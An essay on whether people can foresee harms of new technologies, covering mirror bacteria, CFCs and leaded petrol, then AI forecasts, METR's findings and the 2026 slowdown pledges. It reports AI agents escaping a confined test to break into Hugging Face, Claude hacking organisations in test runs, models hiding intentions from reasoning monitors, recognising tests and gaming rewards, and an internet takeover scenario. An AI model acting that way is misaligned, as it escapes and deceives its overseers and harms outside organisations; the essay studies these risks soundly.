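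The immunologist Timothy Hand's experience shows why the second step took so long. He was not worried at first, because the immune system can make antibodies against any shape. Then he looked at the earlier stages of the response and saw that the cells that detect invaders use receptors that are also left- or right-handed. An immunologist could see this once asked, but a chemist building mirror proteins had no reason to know it. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), a University of Minnesota researcher who had worked on mirror cells admits missing the early signs and concludes that "we were lucky to catch the problem in time".

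| | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | About 1930 | 1923 | None |
| Somebody named the kind of harm | 1974 | Before 1923 | 1992 |
| Somebody worked out how it would happen | 1974 (polar hole: 1986–87) | By 1925 | 2022–24 |
| Forecast of when | Too slow | Right | Ten to 30 years, untested |
| Main action | Treaty in 1987 | US phase-out, 1970s to 1996 | From 2024 |

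Some scientists doubt the mirror-bacteria warning, noting that glycans, the sugar chains on the surfaces of cells, already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that immune systems recognise both. The biotechnologist Andy Ellington puts mirror organisms at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Nobody can settle the question by building a mirror bacterium, but researchers could test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who thinks this should be the next thing to check and shouldn't be hard. The warning therefore rests on good reasoning that nobody has yet fully tested, as Molina and Rowland's did in 1974, before ozone loss proved worse than they had forecast.

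### What institutions did, and what they left open

By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent the creation of mirror life, according to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*. The German government's advisory committee on biological safety supported the main findings of the 2024 analysis. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and several American funders said they would not pay for research aimed at mirror organisms. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to agree on red lines.

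The firmest measure came in July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for a class of dangerous experiments that includes creating mirror organisms. The policy states that stopping all such research in the country would take further legislation. Institutions that take no federal money need not comply, though the policy strongly encourages them to set up equivalent oversight. In The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, scientists who co-hosted a meeting on the subject in Singapore that September note that no binding global prohibition exists and that much private work falls outside the funding limits.

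### Why restraint was easier than in 1939 or 1975

Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, contrast mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which diplomats tried to control only after the United States had used them and other states wanted them. Nobody has a mirror bacterium, and a state would gain little from having one. Making one would probably take more than ten years, or somewhat less with a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, so very few groups could try. Two of the 38 authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. Scientists who gave up the goal therefore did not fall behind rivals, whereas the French physicists of 1939 thought they would if they kept quiet.

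Biologists had restrained themselves before, though under different conditions. In the early 1970s they learned to move genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at another laboratory, phoned him to object. In 1974 Berg and others asked scientists worldwide to pause certain experiments, and in February 1975 they met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to work out rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976 that matched safety precautions to the risk of each experiment.

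The historian Luis Campos, whom Ornes interviewed, calls Asilomar "incredibly messy and human", though people often cite it as proof that scientists can govern themselves. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, hardly anyone discussed the people an accident would affect, and the participants started writing guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability.

The biologists at Asilomar wanted to resume work soon, because many laboratories could already do the experiments and people expected valuable medicines from them. They accepted a short pause and then rules graded by risk. Giving up the technique, as the 38 scientists propose for mirror bacteria, would have had little support. Asilomar is also weak evidence that foresight prevents disasters, because there may have been no disaster to prevent. Most of the feared hazards did not appear, and the authorities relaxed the rules within a few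 years. The pause was still reasonable, because it did little harm and nobody yet knew how dangerous the experiments were.

The conditions that favour restraint on mirror bacteria could change. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some scientists may still try to create it, because they doubt the danger, think they can control it or want a weapon. They advise the United States to work with China in particular and to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. In 1939, by contrast, suspicion of Germany was the reason to build an atomic bomb.

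### Popper: nobody can know tomorrow's discoveries today

The philosopher Karl Popper gave an argument, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), that seems to rule out foresight of this kind:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational methods what people will come to know, since anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it.
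3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Midgley's position in 1930 fits the argument well. The danger of CFCs depended on chemistry that nobody had yet discovered, so he could not have foreseen it by being more careful.

However, the argument does not rule out conditional predictions, which Popper accepted. These are predictions of what will follow if somebody does a certain thing. "If anyone makes a mirror bacterium, immune systems may not detect it" relies only on present knowledge. Making such an organism does not require an unimaginable discovery either. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala says she could list what has to happen first.

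Popper's argument does not apply to knowledge that somebody else already has. The biologists at the 2019 workshop had no immunologist among them, which an organiser can fix by inviting one. Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, was in a similar position when he said that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, defends Leahy as a competent man whose expertise made the bomb look absurd, but many physicists could have corrected him at the time. Inventors can therefore remove some of their ignorance by consulting more widely. Consulting would not have removed the ignorance that led to the ozone hole, and nobody can say in advance how much ignorance of that kind there is.

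### Collingridge: early control is cheap but blind

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about the fourth step. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Henderson had predicted much the same for leaded petrol, including that there would be cars that could run only on it.

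The phase-out of CFCs shows that late control can work if there are few producers and good substitutes. But it works only for harms that people can survive and reverse. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct later, and a mirror bacterium that had spread around the world would be among the hardest to correct.

The other reply is that early control needs less knowledge if people give up little by stopping. If a technology would bring benefits worth B and a disaster would cost D, the technology is not worth building once the chance of disaster exceeds B/D. If mirror bacteria were worth $10 billion more than other ways of making the same drugs, and a disaster cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of world output, the threshold would be one in 10,000. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the 38 scientists could make their case without proving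 that disaster was likely.

The molecular biologist Ting Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, objects that precaution about such distant dangers would justify restricting almost any science. He says it would have been premature to ban alternating current long before the electrification of cities. But if alternating current promised $100 trillion and its worst accident would have cost $1 trillion, B/D would be 100. The probability of disaster can't exceed 1, so the calculation would not have supported a ban.

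Zhu's argument is stronger for the research that comes before a mirror organism. Since 2016 his laboratory has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because it could speed up the discovery of new drugs. Adamala would stop short of mirror ribosomes, because she thinks the path from there to a mirror organism would be fairly direct. A RAND scientist writing in Issues in Science and Technology wants a "firebreak" wide enough that no malicious group could cross it, even if that meant giving up useful applications. Work at this stage has real benefits and does no harm by itself, so B is larger and the case for stopping is weaker. Precaution is therefore harder at the early stages, where most scientists work.

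Zhu would prefer rules that change as knowledge grows, with a checkpoint when somebody first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. Kalra and colleagues answer that such rules offer little protection here, because there are few reliable warning signs and containment might fail at the first success. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported SpudCell, an ordinary, non-mirror cell built from non-living components, which could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It probably falls short of Zhu's checkpoint, but it came within about a year of his proposal, and people could argue for a long time about whether the next version reaches it.

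### A mirror bacterium, or a list of harms

The strong claim would fail if somebody made a mirror bacterium while the warning stood unrefuted. An earlier sign of failure would be a laboratory assembling a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, which Adamala and colleagues want to prevent. Continued restraint would be weak evidence for the claim at present, because almost nobody can make a mirror bacterium or wants to. It would be much stronger evidence if it continued after the cost fell to a few million dollars or a drug company found a profitable use.

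This test covers only dangers that people have already imagined. To find out how often people imagine dangers in time, researchers would have to start from the harms. They could list the serious harms that new technologies caused over, say, the next 20 years, and check whether anyone had described each one in print before the technology came into wide use. If nobody had described most of them by then, as with the ozone damage from CFCs, foresight would be a poor safeguard even if every warning led to action.

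## How well AI's makers foresaw AI

CFCs were in use for more than 40 years before anyone imagined the harm they could do, but people imagined machines taking control when computers still filled whole rooms and could barely play draughts. These early warnings support the foresight claim much better than the history of CFCs does, but the claim also depends on how far AI's makers have got beyond identifying the danger.

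### Warnings from 1951 to 1965

Alan Turing, the mathematician who had described the general-purpose computer in 1936, gave a talk in 1951 called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He argued that machines able to learn from experience would soon outstrip people, and that we should then expect them to take control. In a BBC broadcast the same year, he mentioned switching off the power at strategic moments to keep machines subservient. He said the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

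The mathematician Norbert Wiener explained more of the mechanism in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). His example was a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Wiener argued that even if people could in principle understand such a machine's strategy, they might understand it too late, because the machine acts faster than they can follow. He warned that anyone who starts a machine they can't interrupt should be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire". Five years later, Good described the intelligence explosion and hoped for a machine docile enough to explain how to control it.

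In terms of the four steps of foresight, all three men named the harm, and Wiener worked out part of how it would happen. None of them explained how to find out what purpose a machine has ended up with. Engineers need a way to do this because developers train models on vast amounts of text and learn what the models can do mostly by testing them. Good came closest to predicting the design of today's models, a very large artificial neural network, though he suggested linking its neurons by tiny radio transmitters.

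Early predictions about AI mostly set dates that were too soon. In 1950 Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of typed conversation, but computers took roughly 25 years longer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before 2000. By the 2020s, forecasters had good reason to discount predictions that set early dates.

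### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record on short-range questions. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI, and the table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

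| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result is the most striking, but a single miss proves little. If 38 unrelated outcomes each had a 2.3% chance of happening, there would be a 59% chance of at least one happening. AI beating expectations on all four questions is stronger evidence, but the four results are not independent, because the same general progress in language models lay behind them all.

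The forecasters overestimated progress in two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did, and experts expected 60 times as much. Both technologies depend on building expensive equipment, which should be slow if Thorstad's bottleneck argument is right. Two technologies are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that forecasts about software and heavy industry may need different corrections.

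Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extension either. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to foresee an intelligence explosion, because trend extension works well when the pace stays the same, and an explosion is by definition a change of pace.

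In METR's small pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress if AI had already outdone human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The median expert said 20.5% and the median superforecaster 18%. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to grow faster, and at Anthropic in 2026 they were right. The doubling there was less than threefold, so it does not show that their estimates were too low.

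### AI 2027 and the update of November 2026

The best-known detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). In this month-by-month scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario.

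The group later stressed that 2027 had been its most likely year, while its median dates were somewhat later. A year can be more likely than any other and still have only, say, a 15% chance, so readers who took the title as a prediction that 2027 was more likely than not had misread it.

The group has revised its dates every few months since. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo said at the turn of the year that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought the dates forward again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) brought them forward slightly more. The table shows Kokotajlo's own forecasts. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. The bar is higher for a "superhuman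 AI researcher", as the company would have to prefer relying on such AIs alone to relying on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI takes over AI research | 2027 most likely year, median later |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
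| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The last revision was the largest. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, five days after METR reported on Anthropic, and gave METR's report as the biggest single reason. If AI alone was multiplying Anthropic's pace by about 1.7, real progress was five months ahead of the scenario, which has AI reaching that effect around April 2027. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. They also estimated a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down by much.

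Someone who took a 4% forecast literally should not abandon it so easily. Suppose, for illustration, that METR had a 90% chance of reporting a speed-up this large if it was real, and a 20% chance of reporting one by mistake if it wasn't. A forecaster who started at 4% should then end at about 16%, still thinking that METR had probably made an error. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence too, but they changed their view so much that they can't have put much trust in their model's 4%. Anyone who relied on the August dates would have wanted to know that.

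They reached the new dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs in the same way gives late 2027, and the gains that staff report give mid-2028. The group also ran its own model, and the runs that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027.

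The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use Anthropic's figures from the same few months. If Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, those dates would all be too early. Keeping only the matching runs is also a problem because the model had assigned them a low probability, so its structure may be wrong as well as its settings. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but could not reach a strong conclusion.

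Other informed people disagree about how far to move their forecasts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had expected much of METR's result and still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly less than even. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. Progress also looks slower by another measure. Naam found that the length of the tasks OpenAI's models could do reliably fell behind the scenario between June and October.

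### METR's own surprise

METR's staff did not expect what they measured. METR says that a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably to compensate. Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

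METR expected steady progress because of diminishing returns and scarce inputs, the first two opposing forces in the balancing claim. Both forces can still be real, since a feedback loop below the threshold can double the pace of progress. But some of the people best qualified to judge how strong these forces are had overestimated them.

thezvi thinks nobody should have been surprised. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that AI was speeding up their work, and six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put its own speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He has a point, but outsiders also had reasons for doubt. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an AI company can gain from seeming to move fast. On the other hand, its public risk report in August had erred in the opposite direction and understated the acceleration.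 Someone trying to correct for the company's bias could not have known which way to correct.

AI's makers were also unsure, and they couldn't agree on how fast AI was improving, which made its future difficult to foresee. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but, KSL reports, added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

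Anthropic made one bold prediction, that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. It meant, roughly, a system that could match Nobel laureates in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* put the chance at about 6% and gave the company some credit for committing to a prediction. The deadline has not yet passed, and the events of 2026 have made the prediction look less far-fetched, though whether it comes true will depend partly on how strictly people define "powerful".

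### Accidents of a foreseen kind

METR also investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together during the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's staff had foreseen that the agents might get out and cause harm, which is why they confined the test, but the barrier failed.

Training can also go wrong in ways that were foreseen. In 2025 a team at OpenAI showed that penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning can teach it to hide them.

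Developers can know that penalising a model's written reasoning may teach it to hide its shortcuts, and still apply such a penalty by mistake. Suppose they mean to penalise only the shortcuts themselves, such as satisfying a test without doing the task properly, but an error in the set-up applies the penalty to the written reasoning as well. The model might then mention its shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them, and anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would overestimate how much it had improved.

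The Hugging Face break-in counts against the claim that people can ward off whatever they can imagine. In the makers' favour, it also shows that they can learn from mistakes as long as the mistakes stay small. OpenAI could disclose the incident, and METR could study it, because it was not severe enough to stop them. Turing and Wiener, writing in advance, could not learn this way.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

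The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later used the name Vingean uncertainty for a more exact form of Vinge's remark that human models fail once something smarter than people exists. The usual example is a weak chess player facing a champion. The weak player can't predict every move the champion will make, because anyone who could would play just as well. But the weak player can predict with great confidence that the champion will win.

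The result of a chess game can be much easier to predict than its moves. Someone who has never played chess can work out from the ratings that a player rated 2,800 can expect to score 99% against a player rated 2,000. But a spectator with a 50% chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting 40 in a row right.

Popper's argument about future discoveries reaches a similar conclusion, but AI makes prediction even harder. A mirror bacterium would have the same properties however much chemists learned about it, but a system that plans can look for actions its makers failed to consider, and the better it plans, the more often it will find them.

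People can predict that a stronger chess player will win because they know the player's goal and the rules list every legal move. Outside chess, if developers don't know an AI's goal, they can predict only that a more capable AI will achieve it more often. They also can't list every move available to the AI, as OpenAI's staff found in July.

An AI's makers can study it in ways that a chess player cannot study an opponent. They can copy the system, run it through thousands of trial situations and look inside it while it works, which can teach them a lot about how it tends to behave. But tests cover only the situations that testers think of, and a system that can recognise a test may behave differently during one. How much this weakens the evidence depends on how well researchers can read a model's intentions directly, which they can do only in part.

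The claim that creators can foresee an innovation smarter than themselves therefore holds for its outcomes but largely fails for its methods. As a safeguard, a list of forbidden methods works when its author knows which ones the system might use. Limits on what the system can reach, or on what it can change without a person's approval, don't require anyone to predict its methods, although they can fail too. Someone who expects a system to cause a disaster also knows enough to refuse to build it, even without knowing how the disaster would happen.

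### Better forecasts, and plans that need no date

The best reply to this record is that forecasting is improving, partly because of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver guessed AI would match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. On the Institute's test, the median member of the public ranked second in 2024, behind only the superforecasters. By October 2025 the median member of the public had fallen to 22nd as AI models moved ahead, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

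The evidence so far favours Cowen, although AI has not clearly matched the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* still placed AI systems behind them, but about level with people who forecast actively. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* describes AI systems as close to top humans in accuracy and improving rapidly.

Astral Codex Ten describes two possible futures for AI forecasting. If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of how predictable the world is, AI will level off near their accuracy. Otherwise, AI will far surpass them. The results so far fit both possibilities, since AI would first have to approach the best humans in either case.

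Even AIs that forecast very well might not help much with the forecasts that matter most here. The questions in these contests usually have answers within months, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about long-run risks. An AI asked to predict a much smarter successor would also face Vinge's limit, though it would start closer to the successor's level than a person would.

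The other part of the reply is that a warning can guide precautions without an exact date. Eli Lifland, the lead author of the November update, moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. If a safeguard takes two years to build, someone who planned around 2030 could have put off starting until 2028, but by the new date the work should have begun in 2025. A planner who worked from the earliest plausible date would have avoided this mistake, and would have needed only a rough estimate of that date.

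Starting early costs money, and some of it will be wasted if AI arrives late. That waste is easy to accept for a safeguard that is useful anyway, such as better security at laboratories, but much harder to accept for one that requires giving up a profitable product. Zvi argues that a plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027 is as badly designed as one that works only if they happen later. Turing's thousand-year window would have justified some research on control, but not sacrifices such as giving up a profitable product.

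### Forecasts written before training

Laboratories could fairly test the foresight claim by writing down, before they train each new model, how capable they expect it to be and what unwanted behaviour they expect. Outsiders could then score the forecasts. According to thezvi, Anthropic has already done part of this in private by showing METR forecasts of a future model's results.

Forecasts of abilities are simple to score. If a laboratory gives 90% ranges for 20 measurements, about two results should fall outside them, and eight would mean that its staff are badly overconfident. For unwanted behaviour, outsiders would need to count how many serious incidents matched a danger on the list and, separately, how many of those a precaution stopped. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as a listed danger, but not as one that a precaution stopped.

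The claim would gain support if laboratories' ranges stayed accurate and their lists covered nearly every serious incident through several generations of more capable models. It would fail if surprises became more common as the models improved, even with AI helping to write the forecasts. The AI Futures Project's prediction of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 may provide an earlier result, since anyone can check it at the end of that year. But the prediction assumes no substantial slowdown, so nobody will be able to score it if companies slow development substantially.

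## The slowdown pledges of autumn 2026

Biologists gave up on making mirror bacteria, but few of them had much to gain from it. AI companies have a great deal to gain from better models, and their rivals are only a few months behind. If people supply an opposing force by choosing restraint, that choice is hardest for these companies. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some of their work, and outsiders tried to estimate how much difference it made.

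### Amodei's essay of 12 September

The pledges followed a run of accidents. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by Meta in August and Google in September. In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the text, signed by 1,224 of them. They asked the US government to help develop the means for a slowdown, rather than asking for a slowdown itself, because every company and country was under strong pressure not to slow down alone.

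Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also warned that a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face break-in, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but that by 2026 there was plenty to study and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

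He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the plan, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The rivals' support therefore committed them to little, since the steps that would have set them back most needed the agreement of governments that had just rejected the plan.

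In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that the company asking everyone to slow down was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

### The offers of 30 November

Anthropic went further after its stock-market debut on 19 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law and announced several voluntary measures, of which three bear directly on pace:

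- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt.

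Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He still thought a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believed people could build it safely.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

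### Perplexity, and what it misses

A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a measure for such a limit. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Researchers score it on text it has not seen by averaging −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. This average is the loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

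Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own loss scores. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics one after another. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the later model would assign the true text about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

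Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that companies agree not to cross a given score until their monitoring of models reaches a concrete milestone. Unlike a list of forbidden abilities, such a limit doesn't require anyone to guess which ability comes next.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he objected to a limit based on loss, mainly because loss measures only pretraining, while the reinforcement learning that follows can make a model much more capable without changing the loss. The table gives his figures for four OpenAI models, from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.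 The last column is the score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure once it determines what they may build. Worse, a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score by any means. Anthropic's automated tests found less misbehaviour in its larger recent models than in its smaller ones, although Kaplan warns that models increasingly recognise such tests.

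These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but nobody had quite proposed one. Pachocki wanted "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan wants capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors and waiting periods. Kaplan also concedes that a model with better pretraining can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Loss may therefore be a fair guide to when people stop being able to follow a model's reasoning, even though it ranks abilities badly.

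The computing power used in training would be easier to check than either, but Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a limit at that level would not have covered them.

### Why six weeks shrinks to two or three days

The AI Futures Project put Anthropic's pledges into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the project thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The reasons are easiest to see in order:

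1. The delay postpones one training run. Anthropic's researchers keep testing ideas, using the models they already have.
2. The chips reserved for that run are free for other work in the meantime, such as experiments or further training of existing models.
3. When pretraining starts in January, it will use whatever the researchers discovered during the delay, so the resulting model should be better than the one they would have started in November.
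4. The main loss is therefore the help that the new model would have given to research for those six weeks, over and above the help the old model gives.

If this extra help would have sped up research by 6%, going without it for 42 days would set research back by about 6% of 42 days, or two and a half days. The 6% is only an illustration, but it shows why the delay would be days, whereas stopping all research for six weeks would have delayed it by about six weeks.

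The 14-day wait does more, because it applies to every new frontier model.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The total delay can exceed the length of a single wait because each model that arrives a little late also starts helping to build its successor later. A fourteen-day wait also delays more progress when research is moving faster. Amodei reasonably compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, but it slows development only slightly.

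In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. Even the longer delay is only about a third of an extra year, the shorter of the periods Amodei had asked for in September. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so the broad agreement between the two estimates is little evidence that the model is right. An earlier version of the model had not predicted a speed-up like Anthropic's so soon.

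The pledge also had purposes besides delaying capabilities. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Six more weeks of that work before training starts could matter more than the two or three days. Still, the pledge gave little extra time to anyone outside Anthropic.

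### The race as a payoff table

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the standard explanation for small pledges. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this structure. Company A's result comes first, and higher numbers are better.

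| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down.

The result changes if racing alone is dangerous for the company that does it. Suppose A gets only 2 for racing while B slows down, because A might lose control of what it builds. A's best choice is then to slow down if B slows down, and still to race if B races. It is now stable for both to slow down, but each company has to trust the other to do it. Which table applies depends on how dangerous the people in charge think AI is, so an accident that frightens them can change which one applies.

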